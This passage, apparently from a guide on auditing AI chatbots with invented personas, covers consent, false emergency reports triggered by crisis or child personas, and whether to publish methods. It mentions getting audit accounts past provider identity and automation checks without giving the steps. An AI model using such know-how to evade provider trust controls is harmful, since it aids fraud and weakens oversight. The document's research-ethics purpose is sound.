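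Donors can't consent for the relatives and colleagues whose secrets appear in their chats, but researchers can let donors delete those conversations before sharing the rest, and can publish only totals. If researchers analyze the chats with a commercial model, its terms may limit the analysis. OpenAI forbids using its services to classify individuals by personal traits or infer sensitive attributes about them, which could cover guessing a donor's health or age.

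### Personas in danger

A realistic persona can set off a real emergency response. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that ChatGPT directs people in crisis to local help, and that the company acts when it detects possible plans for violence. OpenAI and SpaceXSI report suspected child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic also contacts the authorities when a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse.

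One of the Meta contractors' personas was a pregnant 13-year-old who asked where to buy pills. If a provider had mistaken the persona for a real child and reported the case, investigators could have spent time searching for someone who didn't exist. According to The Next Web, two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED said the material did not amount to soliciting child abuse images. Former contractors still found the work alarming, and one said colleagues feared they might be generating or preserving such images. An auditor should never try to produce such images in a covert test, because possessing them can be a crime whatever the purpose.

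An audit of debt advice could cause a smaller version of the same problem. People in despair may need free counselling most, so an auditor might want a persona who says she can't go on. The chatbot would probably respond to the risk of suicide before the debt, and an employee might review the account. Missed payments and lost sleep would make the persona's situation serious without suggesting an emergency. Disclosed testing is a safer way to learn how a chatbot treats suicidal users. In either case, the auditor can leave a dated description of the personas with a lawyer or ethics board, who could quickly confirm to the police, if asked, that a persona is invented.

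### Whether to publish the methods

Other researchers can't check an audit properly without its prompts, code and account set-up. Missing code slowed the replication of earlier TikTok audits. But if auditors publish this material, a provider can use it to train a detector, as researchers did with TrackMeNot's decoys. Fraudsters could also learn from it how to create accounts that pass a company's checks.

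Prompts, answers and statistical code from an audit are of little use to a fraudster, so an auditor can publish them after the test and write new prompts for the next one. Details of how accounts passed identity or device checks are more dangerous to publish and less useful for interpreting the results. Auditors can describe those steps in general terms and show the full record to a few reviewers in confidence.

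OpenAI's bug bounty rewards reports of ways to bypass its controls on automation or manipulate the signals it uses to decide which accounts to trust. An auditor who finds such a weakness while setting up personas could report it and help the company stop fraud, but would probably lose the accounts that depend on it.
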